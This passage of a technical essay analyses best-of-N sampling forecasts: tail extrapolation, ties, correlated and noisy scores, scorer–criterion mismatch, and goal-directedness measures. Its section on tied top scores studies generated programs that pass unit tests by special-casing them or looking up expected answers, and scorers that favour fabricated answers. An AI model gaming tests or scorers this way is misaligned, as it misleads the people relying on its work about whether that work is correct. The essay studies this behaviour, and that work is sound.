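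4. Predict an average winning score of μ + σ × E(N), where E(N) is the average highest value among N draws from a standard Gaussian. It is 2.51 for N = 100, 3.24 for N = 1,000 and 3.85 for N = 10,000.

Suppose the ten best of 100 pilot headlines have predicted click rates with a mean of 3.0% and a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. Then σ is 0.97 percentage points and μ is 1.29%, and the method predicts a top score of 4.4% for N = 1,000 and 5.0% for N = 10,000. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the predictions would be 4.8% and 5.5%. A standard deviation estimated from ten scores can easily be off by that much.

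The paper proves a bound on the error. With probability at least 1 − δ, and once m is large enough, the prediction differs from the true average winning score by at most a constant times

√(log N × log(1/δ)/m) + (1 − α/2)^N

The square-root term is the sampling error. It halves when the pilot is four times as large, and it grows slowly with N, increasing by a factor of only 1.4 from a thousand candidates to a million. The other term covers the case where no candidate reaches the tail, and at N = 100 it is already below 0.00003. The paper doesn't give the constant a numerical value, so a forecaster can't compute an error bar from the bound. The bound also holds only if the tail is Gaussian.

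The evidence for a Gaussian tail is encouraging but narrow. The researchers took two half-finished answers to competition mathematics problems, had the small model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct complete each one 5,000 times, and scored the results with the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2. A Gaussian fitted to all the scores had an R² (where 1 is a perfect fit) of 0.985 for one answer and 0.971 for the other. Fitting only the top 20% of scores raised these to 0.996 and 0.999. Nine more cases looked similar when plotted. However, all the cases use the same small model and scorer, and 5,000 draws contain few if any scores from the top ten-thousandth of the distribution.

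The choice of curve matters more the further one extrapolates. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes another method, which it credits to Jones and colleagues, that treats the upper tail as exponential. The forecaster plots the logarithm of the share of scores above each level, fits a straight line to the highest ones and extends it. According to the paper, this is accurate only if the plot stays nearly straight, which it doesn't for a Gaussian tail. An exponential tail matched to the same ten headlines (mean 3.0%, standard deviation 0.4 points) predicts a winner at 4.7% for N = 1,000, close to the Gaussian's 4.4%. For a million candidates, the exponential tail predicts 7.4% and the Gaussian 6.0%, and ten scores are too few to tell which is right.

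Li, Qian and Mou tested their forecast by using it to guide a search. The language model generates several 100-token openings and completes each one a few dozen times. The method then predicts the best score each opening would reach with a large budget, and uses the remaining budget on the opening with the highest prediction. They ran this with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three sets of competition problems (AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025), again with a Skywork scorer. They report higher total scores than plain best-of-N at every budget. In one comparison at 500 generations per problem, choosing openings by predicted best score gave a total of 91.2, compared with 61.5 for choosing them by average score.

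The size of the advantage is uncertain because the paper gives two different AIME 2024 totals for plain best-of-1,000 with the Qwen model, 247.1 and 337.9. The search results also don't show how accurate the forecasts are, since the search works if the forecasts rank the openings in roughly the right order. At a budget of 1,000, the researchers completed each opening 65 times, so the top 10% contained six or seven scores. That may be enough to pick a promising opening, but it is a weak basis for predicting its best score.

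Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *What should post-training optimize?*, use the same Gaussian tail to train models for best-of-N from a few draws per prompt. They say other tail shapes would also work if a few parameters can describe them.

Whatever the tail shape, this kind of extrapolation predicts the winning score, not the content of the output. You can't tell from a forecast of "about 5% predicted clicks at N = 10,000" whether the headline will be a question. Correctness also doesn't always rise with the score. Using 512 stored answers to each of 1,319 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, Schweisthal and colleagues found that the winner's average score kept rising with N while the share of correct winners peaked and then fell.

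Forecasting a trait beyond the pilot therefore requires two tail fits, one for candidates with the trait and one for those without it. Yano and colleagues analyze this kind of competition between tails. If only 1% of headlines are questions, a pilot of 1,000 contains about ten, and the top tenth of those is a single headline. To fit that tail, the forecaster would need a far larger pilot or a prompt that makes the language model write only questions. The prompt requires fewer samples, but the questions it produces may score differently from those the model writes without being told to.

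### Why each prompt needs its own estimate

A site that publishes fifty articles a day might prefer one large pilot across all of them to fifty small ones, but ranking all the scores together would be a mistake. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* explains that reward models trained on preferences learn only which of two answers to the *same* prompt is better, so their raw scores aren't comparable between prompts. Headlines for one article might take most of the top places in a combined ranking just because the scorer tends to give that article higher scores.

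Averaging success rates is safer but hides the differences between prompts. Suppose the scorer always ranks responses with some trait first, and the chance p of drawing such a response is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across prompts. The failure rate for one prompt, (1 − p)^N, falls exponentially with N, but the average across prompts is 1/(N + 1), which falls much more slowly.

At N = 9 the average failure rate is 10%, and at N = 99 it is 1%. For a single prompt with p = 0.5, it is 0.2% at N = 9 and about 10^−30 at N = 99. The average falls more slowly because some prompts have a very small p. At N = 9, the scorer forecast is 90% accurate overall, but on the 7% of prompts where p is below 0.074, the sampler fails more often than it succeeds, so the forecast is usually wrong.

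Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If the density of success chances p is about C × p^(b−1) near zero, then for large N the average failure rate falls as C × Γ(b) × N^(−b), where Γ is the gamma function. (They state this for minus the logarithm of the average success rate, which is nearly equal to the average failure rate when failures are rare.) Under mild conditions, an average failure rate that follows a power law also implies a density of this form near zero. The even spread is the case b = 1. With b = 1/2, more prompts have tiny success chances, and reducing the average failure rate tenfold takes a hundred times as many candidates.

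Schaeffer and colleagues found such a pile-up of very low success rates in their mathematics data for seven Pythia models. They therefore recommend fitting a distribution to the single-attempt success rates and calculating the average curve from it. The fit includes problems that a model never solved. Their exact success rates are unknown, but the fitted distribution should put the right share of problems below a success rate of one divided by the number of attempts. On the real mathematics data, this method gave exponents close to those from fitting the average curve directly. The evidence that it needs far fewer samples comes from a test on synthetic data.

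This method forecasts the average over a set of prompts, which helps in planning a budget but doesn't locate the crossover for one article. If a trait never appears in 1,000 draws for that article, its chance per draw is probably below 0.3%. The crossover by hit rate is then probably above N = 230, even if the scorer always ranks the trait first. The pilot gives no upper limit on the crossover.

To get a site-wide figure, a forecaster should calculate the rank-weighted curve for each prompt and then average the curves, as *WebGPT* does over questions. Small pilots on many prompts are enough if each has at least N draws, because their errors largely cancel in the average. The errors don't cancel in the crossovers of individual prompts, so those are better reported as a share, such as "at N = 20, the scorer forecast is more accurate for about 70% of articles". When a full pilot for each prompt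 takes too much compute, data from other prompts can help. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* fits a regression on other prompts' scores to predict how high the best answer in a small first batch ranks among all the answers the generator would write for the new prompt.

### Checking the forecast against real outputs

Once the sampler is running, the forecaster can use its outputs to estimate how strongly it selects. For each published headline, the forecaster draws fresh headlines from the generator for the same article, scores them, and finds the share that score no higher than the published one. This share is the published headline's percentile, u. Percentiles are comparable across articles even when raw scores aren't, so the forecaster can combine outputs for different articles in one estimate.

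If outputs are individually improbable, a best-of-N sampler produces percentile u with density N × u^(N−1). The value of N that makes n observed percentiles most likely follows in three steps:

1. The logarithm of their joint density is n log N + (N − 1) × (sum of log u).
2. Its slope with respect to N is n/N + (sum of log u).
3. Setting the slope to zero gives N = −n/(sum of log u).

Suppose three published headlines are at percentiles 0.98, 0.95 and 0.99. Their logarithms add up to −0.0815, so the effective N is 3/0.0815, or about 37. As a check, the average percentile under best-of-N is N/(N + 1), and these three average 0.973, which also gives about 37.

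Three outputs are far too few for a firm conclusion, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 8 to 89. The formula also overestimates N by a factor of n/(n − 1) on average, which is 1.5 here. Replacing n with n − 1 removes that bias and gives an estimate of 25. With 100 outputs, the standard error is about 10% of N. The number of comparison draws per headline should also be several times the suspected N. Otherwise many published headlines will outscore all their comparison draws and get a percentile of exactly 1, which pushes the estimate too high.

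Low percentiles affect the estimate most. Adding a fourth headline at the median would cut the effective N from 37 to about 5. But a best-of-37 sampler would return a headline that low only about once in 10^11 runs, and a best-of-5 sampler would rarely put three headlines out of four at or above the 95th percentile. This mix of percentiles suggests that the system sometimes skips selection. With enough outputs, a forecaster can test for this by raising each percentile, written as a fraction, to the power of the effective N. If the system is a best-of-N sampler, the results should be spread evenly between 0 and 1.

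If the effective N is clearly below the number of candidates drawn, perhaps because many are near-copies, the forecaster should use the effective N in the crossover calculations. A system that draws 100 headlines but has an effective N of 15 returns a headline from the top 1% of the generator's output 14% of the time, compared with 63% for an effective N of 100.

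## When more candidates do not make the forecast accurate

The scorer forecast can stop improving as N grows, even if an editor has estimated everything correctly from a pilot sample. This happens when many candidates tie for the top score, when the candidates aren't independent, or when the scores are mostly noise. Extra candidates can make the forecast worse if the forecaster is wrong about which scorer the sampler uses.

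### Tied top scores

A test suite that reports only pass or fail gives every passing program the same score. Beirami and colleagues assume that no two outputs tie, but their formula still works for the passing programs as a group. If a fraction w of the generator's programs pass, the sampler returns a passing program with probability 1 − (1 − w)^N. The score doesn't affect which passing program it returns. If the sampler breaks ties at random, it returns passing programs in the same proportions as the generator produces them.

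Suppose 20% of a model's programs pass the tests, and 5% of the passing programs do so only by special-casing the tests, for example by looking up the expected answers.

| N | Any passing program | Honest passing program | Special-cased program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 19% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 67% | 64% | 3.4% |
| 20 | 99% | 94% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 5.0% |

As N grows, the forecast "it will pass" quickly becomes very accurate, but the forecast "it will exploit the tests" is wrong at least 19 times in 20 at every N. If the scorer scored programs that special-case the tests even slightly higher than genuine solutions, the forecast of exploitation would be right more than 99.9% of the time at N = 1,000.

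Coarse scales cause the same problem. If a judge gives ten out of ten to 8% of headlines, 36 candidates are enough for a 95% chance of at least one ten, and further candidates mostly add more tens. The KL divergence from the generator can't exceed log(1/w), where w is the share of outputs that get the top score. This limit is 2.5 nats for the judge and 1.6 for the test suite.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured how often wrong programs pass unit tests. They had language models write at least 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of coding problems, and used HumanEval's ordinary unit tests as the scorer. A much larger set of hidden tests then showed which passing programs were correct. They repeated this on a second problem set, MBPP, with 50 programs per task. They resampled until a program passed instead of ranking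 a fixed N, but by Beirami and colleagues' formula for that procedure, the result is again a passing draw from the generator.

A larger share of the weaker models' passing programs were wrong. Some of these models could not match the accuracy of a single GPT-4o attempt even with unlimited attempts. Stroebl and colleagues also assigned each correct program a value of 1 and each wrong one a penalty. The best number of attempts was often below ten even when the attempts carried no penalty, and for a weak model it could be zero if the penalty for a wrong program exceeded the value of a correct one.

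On any one task, the share of wrong programs among the passing ones doesn't depend on N. Across many tasks, the share of wrong programs among the passing ones the sampler returns can rise with N, because extra attempts mainly help it find a passing program on hard tasks, where wrong programs are more common. For example, suppose 80% of programs pass on an easy task and 1% of those are wrong, while 2% pass on a hard task and 40% of those are wrong. Going from one attempt at each task to 100 raises the share of returned passing programs that are wrong from about 2% to about 19%.

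Ties are easy to see in a log because the number of candidates sharing the top score grows in proportion to N. The forecaster can then predict an ordinary draw from the passing outputs, and needs only a sample of them to describe it. An engineer who wants a different result has to change the scorer. An extra test that catches 80% of special-cased programs and passes all the honest ones would cut the special-cased share from 5% to about 1% at every large N.

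The tests are also worth auditing. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) warns that unit tests are less thorough than proof checkers and can both accept incorrect programs and reject correct ones. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects in its own test suite for coding agents, of which 24 rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. In one case, a submission passed every check after the researchers renamed one output field and left its numerical logic unchanged. They concluded that the task tested whether a program fitted the specified interface, not whether it could solve the equations. The tie-breaking rule is worth checking too. If the software returns the shortest of the tied programs, length is effectively a second scorer, and the forecaster should predict short programs.

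### Candidates that are not independent

A system might write one opening and complete it N times to save computation, or write one outline and expand it N times. Strictly speaking, this isn't best-of-N sampling, because the candidates share an opening or outline that would differ in another run.

Suppose 30% of the language model's openings can lead to a question, and a third of the headlines with such an opening are questions. A single draw is a question 10% of the time, as before. If the click model rates every question highest, ten independent candidates produce a question 65% of the time, but ten candidates with a shared opening produce one only 29% of the time. No value of N can raise the shared-opening rate above 30%, so the forecast "it will be a question" never reaches a hit rate of 50%.

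More often, a shared opening shifts the scores without ruling anything out. Suppose the scores are Gaussian and any two in the same batch have correlation ρ. The top score is then √ρ times a part common to the whole batch plus √(1 − ρ) times the highest of N independent parts. *Maximum of sparsely equicorrelated Gaussian fields and applications* (2026) uses the same decomposition. Selection can improve only the second part. With ρ = 0.5, the average top score among 100 candidates is about the same as among 16 independent ones, and the average among 1,000 is about the same as among 56 independent ones.

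At N = 100, the chance that the winner comes from the top 1% of the generator's output falls from 63% to 23%. About 27 independent candidates, not 16, would give the same 23% chance, so the effective N depends on what the forecaster is predicting.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) gives a different formula for the effective number of samples, N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), which is about 2 for 100 candidates with ρ = 0.5. The formula correctly measures how precisely a batch shows the share of correct answers, but it doesn't apply to the top score, which keeps improving as N grows. A forecaster who used it for that purpose would greatly underestimate how strongly the sampler selects.

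A language model with a narrow style writes similar headlines even when every draw is independent, so similar wording alone doesn't prove that candidates depend on one another. In that case, the sampler still returns a headline from the top 1% as often as the formula predicts, but the top 1% is barely better than the rest.

A better check is to generate several batches for the same article and compare their average scores. With 25 independent candidates per batch, the standard deviation of those averages should be 20% of the standard deviation of single scores. If the scores within a batch have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, it would be 72%. With correlated candidates, the effective N estimated from percentiles of published outputs will also be well below the number of candidates drawn.

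The simplest remedy is to start every candidate from scratch. If the generator itself is too repetitive, one can ask it for variety. *Asking a Language Model for Diverse Responses* (Troshin and Fokkens, 2025) compared ordinary parallel sampling with asking a model for all its candidates in one pass, and with asking for them one at a time while showing it the earlier ones. Both alternatives gave more diverse responses of comparable quality. They also change the generator and make the candidates depend on one another, so the forecaster needs a new pilot made of whole batches. One can also use several generators, but their outputs may be correlated too. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) includes this correlation in its model of how to allocate a fixed amount of computation.

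### Noisy scores

When the score is a measured click rate, part of the winner's advantage is luck. How much of it is real follows from a short calculation for Gaussian scores:

1. Let s be the standard deviation of the headlines' true click rates and e the standard deviation of the measurement noise. The measured rates then have variance s² + e².
2. The best estimate of a headline's true advantage over the average headline is its measured advantage times s²/(s² + e²).
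3. This fraction doesn't depend on how many other headlines were in the batch, so it applies to the winner at every N.

If the noise is as large as the true differences, half of the apparent gain is real. This would be roughly the case if a site showed each headline 2,000 times and true click rates averaged 1% with a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points. Of 10 headlines, the one with the highest measured rate would average 1.48% measured and 1.24% true. Of 100, it would average 1.79% measured and 1.39% true. More candidates still raise the true rate, but they also widen the gap between the measured and true rates.

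Noise also increases the number of candidates needed before it is accurate to predict that the winner will be in the top 1%. At N = 100, the winner is in the top 1% by true click rate in 23% of runs, compared with 63% without noise. At N = 1,000, it is in the top 1% in about 48% of runs, compared with practically all runs without noise.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested this calculation on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model wrote four new versions of its instructions. They measured the best version's advantage over the round's average on a small set of test questions and compared it with the advantage on a separate, larger set. With 16 questions in the small set, between 1% and 51% of the measured advantage was real, depending on the model and task. Across nine settings and several test sizes, the Gaussian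 formula predicted the real share with an average error of 6 percentage points. It overestimated that share where the true effects of the rewrites had heavy tails.

Multiplying the winner's measured advantage by the real share gives a better estimate of its true quality. In Hu and Tang's 16-question case, this brought the average estimate to within 0.6 percentage points of the result on the larger set, compared with 5.0 points without the correction. However, if every candidate has the same amount of noise, the correction doesn't change their order, so the sampler returns the same output. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomized experiments, distinguishes how far the winner's measured value exceeds its true value from how much the experimenter loses by picking the wrong option, a loss that depends only on which option is chosen.

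Choosing better candidates requires measuring each one more accurately. With four times as many showings per headline, the noise variance falls to a quarter and the real share rises from 50% to 80%. Asking a language model to rate each candidate many times helps much less. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of one item by the same model were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ratings, because the model tends to repeat its mistakes.

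To find the real share for a particular scorer, one can score the same candidates twice, independently, and calculate the correlation between the two sets of scores. Under the Gaussian assumptions, this correlation equals the real share. One can also split a single set of showings into halves, but each half has twice the noise variance of the full set, so a correlation of one third between the halves means a real share of one half for the full set.

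If the editor only needs an unbiased estimate of how well the winning headline performs, testing that headline again on new data is enough. Hu and Tang found that measuring the gain on 64 questions never used for selection removed the average bias, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

### The intended criterion and the actual scorer

A judge that always overrates long answers makes a systematic error rather than a random one, so a forecaster who knows about the bias should predict long answers. If the forecaster knows only that the developers wanted good answers, they will predict something else, and their forecasts may get worse as N grows.

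In the earlier example, the scorer overrates fabricated answers. Someone who relies on the developers' intentions predicts that the sampler won't return a fabrication, which is right 99% of the time at N = 1 but only 37% of the time at N = 100. Someone who knows the scorer predicts that it will, and this prediction becomes the more accurate one at N = 69.

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) studied how much outputs can improve under a criterion when a scorer trained to imitate that criterion selects them. The intended criterion was a reward model with 70 billion parameters. The researchers had it compare pairs of responses, and trained smaller scorers, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on between 600 and 300,000 of those comparisons. They ran best-of-N with the small scorers on 128 new prompts, at N up to 8,192, and had the large model rate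 the winners. For each small scorer, they recorded the highest average rating its winners received at any N.

That peak rose slowly with the number of comparisons, M. For the smallest scorers, a straight line in √log M fitted the peaks with an R² of 0.992, compared with 0.571 for a line in M. A line in log M fitted nearly as well (0.990), so the exact curve is uncertain, but both logarithmic fits imply steeply diminishing returns. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √log M by only 40%.

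Aouad and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which true ratings are Gaussian with standard deviation σ. The gain in true rating is then at most

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence from the generator and p is the chance that any given response is relevant to the new prompt. K grows with N, but the other term depends only on the training data. If p were 1%, a scorer trained on 600 comparisons would reach its limit at about 35 candidates, and one trained on 300,000 at about 16,000. Beyond that point, the winner's rating by the small scorer keeps rising, but the guaranteed ceiling on its true rating does not.

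The formula gives only an upper bound, so it can't show whether the true rating levels off or falls. The experiment also used another reward model as the intended criterion, not a group of people. The result is still a reason not to use "what the developers wanted" as a forecast when N is large and the scorer learned from little data.

Sriraman and Block show how quickly disagreement between the scorer and the intended criterion can grow with N in the worst case. Let ε be the share of pairs of ordinary draws that the two rank differently. Selection makes no output more than N times as likely, so the two can disagree on at most N × ε of the comparisons between a winner and an ordinary draw. The winner beats an ordinary draw N/(N + 1) of the time by the scorer's ranking, so it must win at least N/(N + 1) − N × ε of the time by the intended criterion.

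With ε = 0.001, this guarantees a win rate of 90% at N = 10, 94% at N = 30 and 89% at N = 100, but guarantees nothing at N = 1,000. The guarantee is strongest when N is about 1/√ε. For a scorer that misjudges one pair in ten, the guaranteed win rate is below 50% at every N. Real scorers can do much better, because the calculation assumes all the errors are among the outputs the scorer rates highest. Sriraman and Block's full theorem compares the sampler with any other way of choosing outputs, and has a loss term that grows as N × ε × log(1/ε). The paper contains no experiments.

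As a remedy, they propose drawing N candidates and returning one at random from the top N/M by score, where M is a chosen limit, not the number of comparisons. With N = 1,000 and M = 30, the system picks one of the top 34. No output becomes more than about 30 times as likely as under the generator, so drawing more candidates no longer increases the influence of the scorer's errors. The scorer in effect becomes a pass/fail test that 1 in 30 draws would pass. The matching forecast is an ordinary draw from the outputs that pass, and it stays accurate as N grows.

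Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, propose a more complicated rule that is pessimistic about uncertain scores, and prove that its performance doesn't fall as N grows. They measure performance by average true reward, on which plain best-of-N can fall short even at the best N. Sriraman and Block use the win rate instead, and prove that the pessimistic rule can do much worse than theirs on that measure. The choice between the two rules depends partly on whether the size of each improvement matters or only how often the output is better.

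A forecaster who can't change the system should simply forecast from the actual scorer, using a pilot sample if its workings are unknown.

### When the two criteria give the same forecast

Knowing the intended criterion is as good as knowing the scorer if both rank all outputs in the same order. Their scores needn't match, because the sampler uses only the order.

When the orders differ, the forecasts stay close as long as N × ε is small. For larger N, their closeness depends on whether the two criteria agree about roughly the top 1/N of the generator's output by score. A scorer that makes many mistakes among mediocre headlines but none among the best is therefore safer at large N than one that makes only a few mistakes, all among the best.

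Predicting a trait of the output requires even less agreement. If an editor wants clear headlines and the click model scores short ones higher, someone using either criterion may predict a short headline. That prediction can remain correct at any N, even if the editor would choose a different short headline from the one the model scores highest.

### Finding out which problem is present

Several of these problems can occur together, so it is worth making all four checks, starting with the cheapest:

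1. Count the candidates that share the top score. If the count grows in proportion to N, treat the output as a generator draw from the tied group, or add a second score to separate them.
2. Score one batch twice. A correlation well below 1 means that much of the winner's advantage is luck. Shrink the predicted score, and collect more data per candidate if the choice matters.
3. Compare the average scores of several batches for the same prompt. If they vary much more than the standard deviation of single scores divided by √N, the candidates have something in common. Generate them separately, or use the effective N.
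4. Use one pilot to simulate the sampler at a small N and a large N, and ask people to judge the winners by the intended criterion. If their judgments improve by a steady fraction of the rise in score, noise may be the whole explanation. If that fraction shrinks as N grows, or the judgments get worse, the scorer and the intended criterion disagree about the top outputs, and the forecast should come from the scorer.

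## What formal measures of goal-directedness say about the sampler

The scorer forecast treats the sampler as if it were pursuing a high score. Researchers have proposed several ways to measure how well such a description fits a system, usually with a mouse in a maze or a shape on a grid as the example. Best-of-N sampling is a good test of these measures because the goal is known to be the scorer's ranking, and N sets how strongly the system selects for it. There is no selection at N = 1, so a measure of how strongly the sampler pursues a high score should be zero there and rise with N.

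### Optimization power

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, ranks all possible outcomes by preference and finds the share that are at least as good as the one a process achieved. The measure, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of one divided by that share. A share of one quarter gives two bits, and a share of one in a million gives about 20. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) restates the share as the probability of doing at least as well by default, and rates an action by the average number of bits over the outcomes it might produce.

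For a sampler, the natural default is one draw from the generator. A single draw matches or beats a winner at percentile F with probability 1 − F, so that winner has −log₂(1 − F) bits. If outputs are individually improbable, the average is a short calculation:

1. The percentile of a single draw is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so −ln(1 − F) has an exponential distribution with mean 1.
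2. The winner has the highest percentile, and therefore the highest of N such exponential values.
3. The highest of N exponential values averages 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N, which is called the N-th harmonic number.
4. Dividing by ln 2 converts this to bits.

The average is 1.4 bits at N = 1, 4.2 at N = 10, 7.5 at N = 100 and 10.8 at N = 1,000. Once N is large, each doubling adds about one bit.

A sampler with no selection still averages 1.4 bits of optimization power, because the measure is never negative and unlucky draws can't cancel lucky ones. It would average the same 1.4 bits if the scorer were reversed. The baseline for judging a sampler by its optimization power is therefore 1.4 bits rather than zero.

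One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay objects to counting every outcome "at least as good" as the actual one, and would instead compare the actual outcome's probability with and without an optimizer. For best-of-N, that ratio is the multiplier N × F^(N−1). A headline at the 90th percentile has 3.3 bits of optimization power, but best-of-100 is about 340 times less likely to publish it than a single draw is, so seeing it is strong evidence against best-of-100. The average base-2 logarithm of the ratio is the KL divergence from the generator in bits, which is 0 at N = 1, 2.0 at N = 10 and 8.5 at N = 1,000.

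Yudkowsky also gives a condition for describing a system by its goal. The description must save more bits in predicting the system's behavior than it takes to state the goal, and no simpler description may predict as well. For example, "it always lands heads" describes a coin more simply than "it wants to land heads" and predicts the same outcomes. Suppose it takes 1,000 bits to describe the click model to someone who already has the generator. The savings exceed those 1,000 bits after about 500 headlines at N = 10 and after about 120 at N = 1,000, but they never do at N = 1.

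*Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a measure that reflects how much better one outcome is than another, as well as their order. One attempt fails because adding a terrible outcome that never happens can make the measured value arbitrarily low. For best-of-N, it is correct to ignore the size of the differences because the sampler uses only the order of the scores.

Vanessa Kosoy proposed a related definition that applies to a system's program instead of its output. Roughly, a system is highly goal-directed if any program that achieves the goal equally well must be much more complex than the goal and the system's beliefs combined. With the goal and beliefs fixed, this is optimization power with the program treated as the outcome and simpler programs treated as more probable by default. A best-of-N sampler can't score very high on this measure for the goal of maximizing the scorer,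 because the sampler is itself a program that does equally well, and it consists of little more than the generator, the scorer and a loop. One version of the definition counts computing time logarithmically, so a tenfold increase in N raises the upper limit on the sampler's score by only a few bits.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

The measure that MacDermott and colleagues propose, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is the gain in log score from predicting behavior with a goal instead of guessing evenly among the options. For a single decision, it works like this:

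1. List the options and give each a utility U under the supposed goal.
2. For each achievable level of average utility, take the most random behavior that reaches it. This gives each option a probability proportional to e^(βU), where β expresses how strongly the system follows the goal.
3. Choose the β that predicts the system's actual behavior best.
4. Take the average log score of that prediction and subtract the log score of an even guess.

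In the paper's example, a mouse goes towards some cheese 80% of the time and away from it the other 20%. The best prediction scores −0.50 on average and a 50/50 guess scores −0.69, so MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would have a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for two options.

In the earlier example, 10% of the generator's headlines are questions, and the click model ranks them above all the others. The options are "question", with utility 1, and "not a question", with utility 0. The site publishes a question with probability P = 1 − 0.9^N. With only two options, some value of β matches any P exactly, so MEG is ln 2 + P ln P + (1 − P) ln(1 − P).

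| N | Chance of a question | Best-fitting β | MEG, in nats | Same measure with the generator as baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10% | −2.2 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 2 | 19% | −1.5 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 41% | −0.4 | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| 7 | 52% | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 65% | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 88% | 2.0 | 0.32 | 1.67 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 10.5 | 0.69 | 2.30 |

MEG is 0.37 with no selection, falls almost to zero at N = 7, and then climbs towards 0.69 as N grows. If MEG is taken at face value, the sampler is more goal-directed with no selection than when it picks the best of ten samples.

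The dip has two causes. MEG compares the system with a 50/50 guess, and a generator that writes questions 10% of the time is far from 50%. MEG also scores acting against a goal as highly as pursuing it. At N = 1 the best-fitting β is negative, so the 0.37 nats are evidence of *avoiding* questions, although no scorer has had any influence yet. Adding candidates raises the chance of a question towards 50%, where the site's choices look like coin tosses, and then past it. MEG is lowest at N = 7, where the scorer forecast also overtakes the generator forecast by hit rate, because both results depend on where the chance of a question lies relative to 50%.

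MacDermott and colleagues point out that their measure doesn't distinguish doing better than random behavior from doing worse, and suggest giving it a minus sign when a system does worse. This removes the dip, and the signed measure rises steadily with N from −0.37, crossing zero between N = 6 and N = 7. But the negative value for an unselected generator still implies that the generator works against questions, when it only writes few of them.

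### The choice of baseline

The even guess also depends on how one labels the options. Suppose the 90% of headlines that aren't questions fall into nine kinds, such as quotations and lists, each making up 10% of what the generator writes. With ten options instead of two, the generator matches an even guess, so MEG is zero at N = 1 and rises to 2.30 nats as N grows, even though the sampler and its headlines haven't changed. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG can change with how finely one divides the options.

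The generator is a better baseline for this sampler. Step 2 then predicts each option with a probability proportional to p × e^(βU), where p is the generator's probability, and step 4 compares the prediction's log score with the generator's instead of an even guess's. The result, shown in the last column of the table, starts at zero, rises with every extra candidate, and doesn't depend on whether the other headlines count as one kind or nine. It equals the KL divergence between sampler and generator for the trait alone. At N = 10 that is 0.89 nats, out of 1.40 for the whole output. The rest comes from selection among headlines of the same kind.

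For a trait with generator frequency p, the new measure can't exceed −ln p, which is 0.69 nats for a trait that half of all draws have and 4.6 nats for a trait that 1% have. MacDermott and colleagues found a similar effect in a 4-by-10 grid where an agent had to reach a goal area without falling off a cliff. When they enlarged the goal area from one square to four, MEG for the true goal fell even though the agent behaved optimally each time, because reaching an easy goal gives little evidence that the agent was pursuing it.

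The generator baseline misses tendencies trained into the generator itself. If a developer trains the generator until 99% of its headlines are questions, the measure stays close to zero at every N, though many people would say that the system as a whole is aimed at questions. The generator baseline isolates what selection adds, which is what a forecaster needs when choosing between the generator and scorer forecasts. Measuring whether the whole system leans towards questions requires a baseline from outside it. For example, using an even guess between question and non-question as the baseline would give 0.64 nats.

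Optimization power has the same difficulty. One commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* argues that finding the right default distribution is basically the entire problem, since getting a taco is much easier in Berkeley than in a desert. For headlines, the default could be random strings instead of generator draws. If only one random string in 10^24 scored as well as an ordinary headline, that headline would have 80 bits of optimization power before any selection. The six or so bits that best-of-100 adds would be small by comparison.

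The baseline can also make the sampler look perfect. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025) compares a system's performance with the best it could have done by making full use of its capabilities. Full use scores 1, and doing no better than uniformly random actions scores 0. If we treat the N candidates as the sampler's capabilities, it makes full use of them and scores 1 for every N above 1, because by construction it returns the highest-scoring candidate. At N = 1 the score is undefined, because the best choice and a random choice are the same.

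Xu and Rivera (2024) make the choice of baseline explicit in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. They pick two ways of producing a system, one more goal-directed than the other, and divide the probability of the observed behavior under the more goal-directed way by its probability under the less goal-directed one. The less goal-directed way might be to choose behavior at random, or to choose a random goal and optimize for it. If we compare producing a headline by best-of-N with producing it by a single draw, the ratio is again N × F^(N−1).

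### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues compare a goal description of a system with a mechanical one, but they do not specify the baseline. They start with equal odds that the system is an "agent" with some error rate ε or a mechanical "device", then use Bayes' rule to update the odds according to how well each hypothesis predicted the behavior.

In their tests, the device hypothesis predicted the triangle's next move from its last move and whatever was directly in front of it. The agent hypothesis had four possible goals, one for each balloon. The results mostly matched intuition:

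| What the triangle did | Log score as a device | Log score as an agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | −18.0 | −37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | −20.1 | −45.6 |
| Went straight to a balloon | −18.2 | −11.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | −141.6 | −144.1 |

In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. An agent hypothesis with a single fixed goal scored −92.1, well below the device hypothesis, which scored −64.5. When Orseau and colleagues allowed occasional changes of goal, the agent hypothesis scored −30.3, well above the device hypothesis. A forecaster who studies a year of headlines could also wrongly assume a single fixed goal if the site replaced its click model halfway through.

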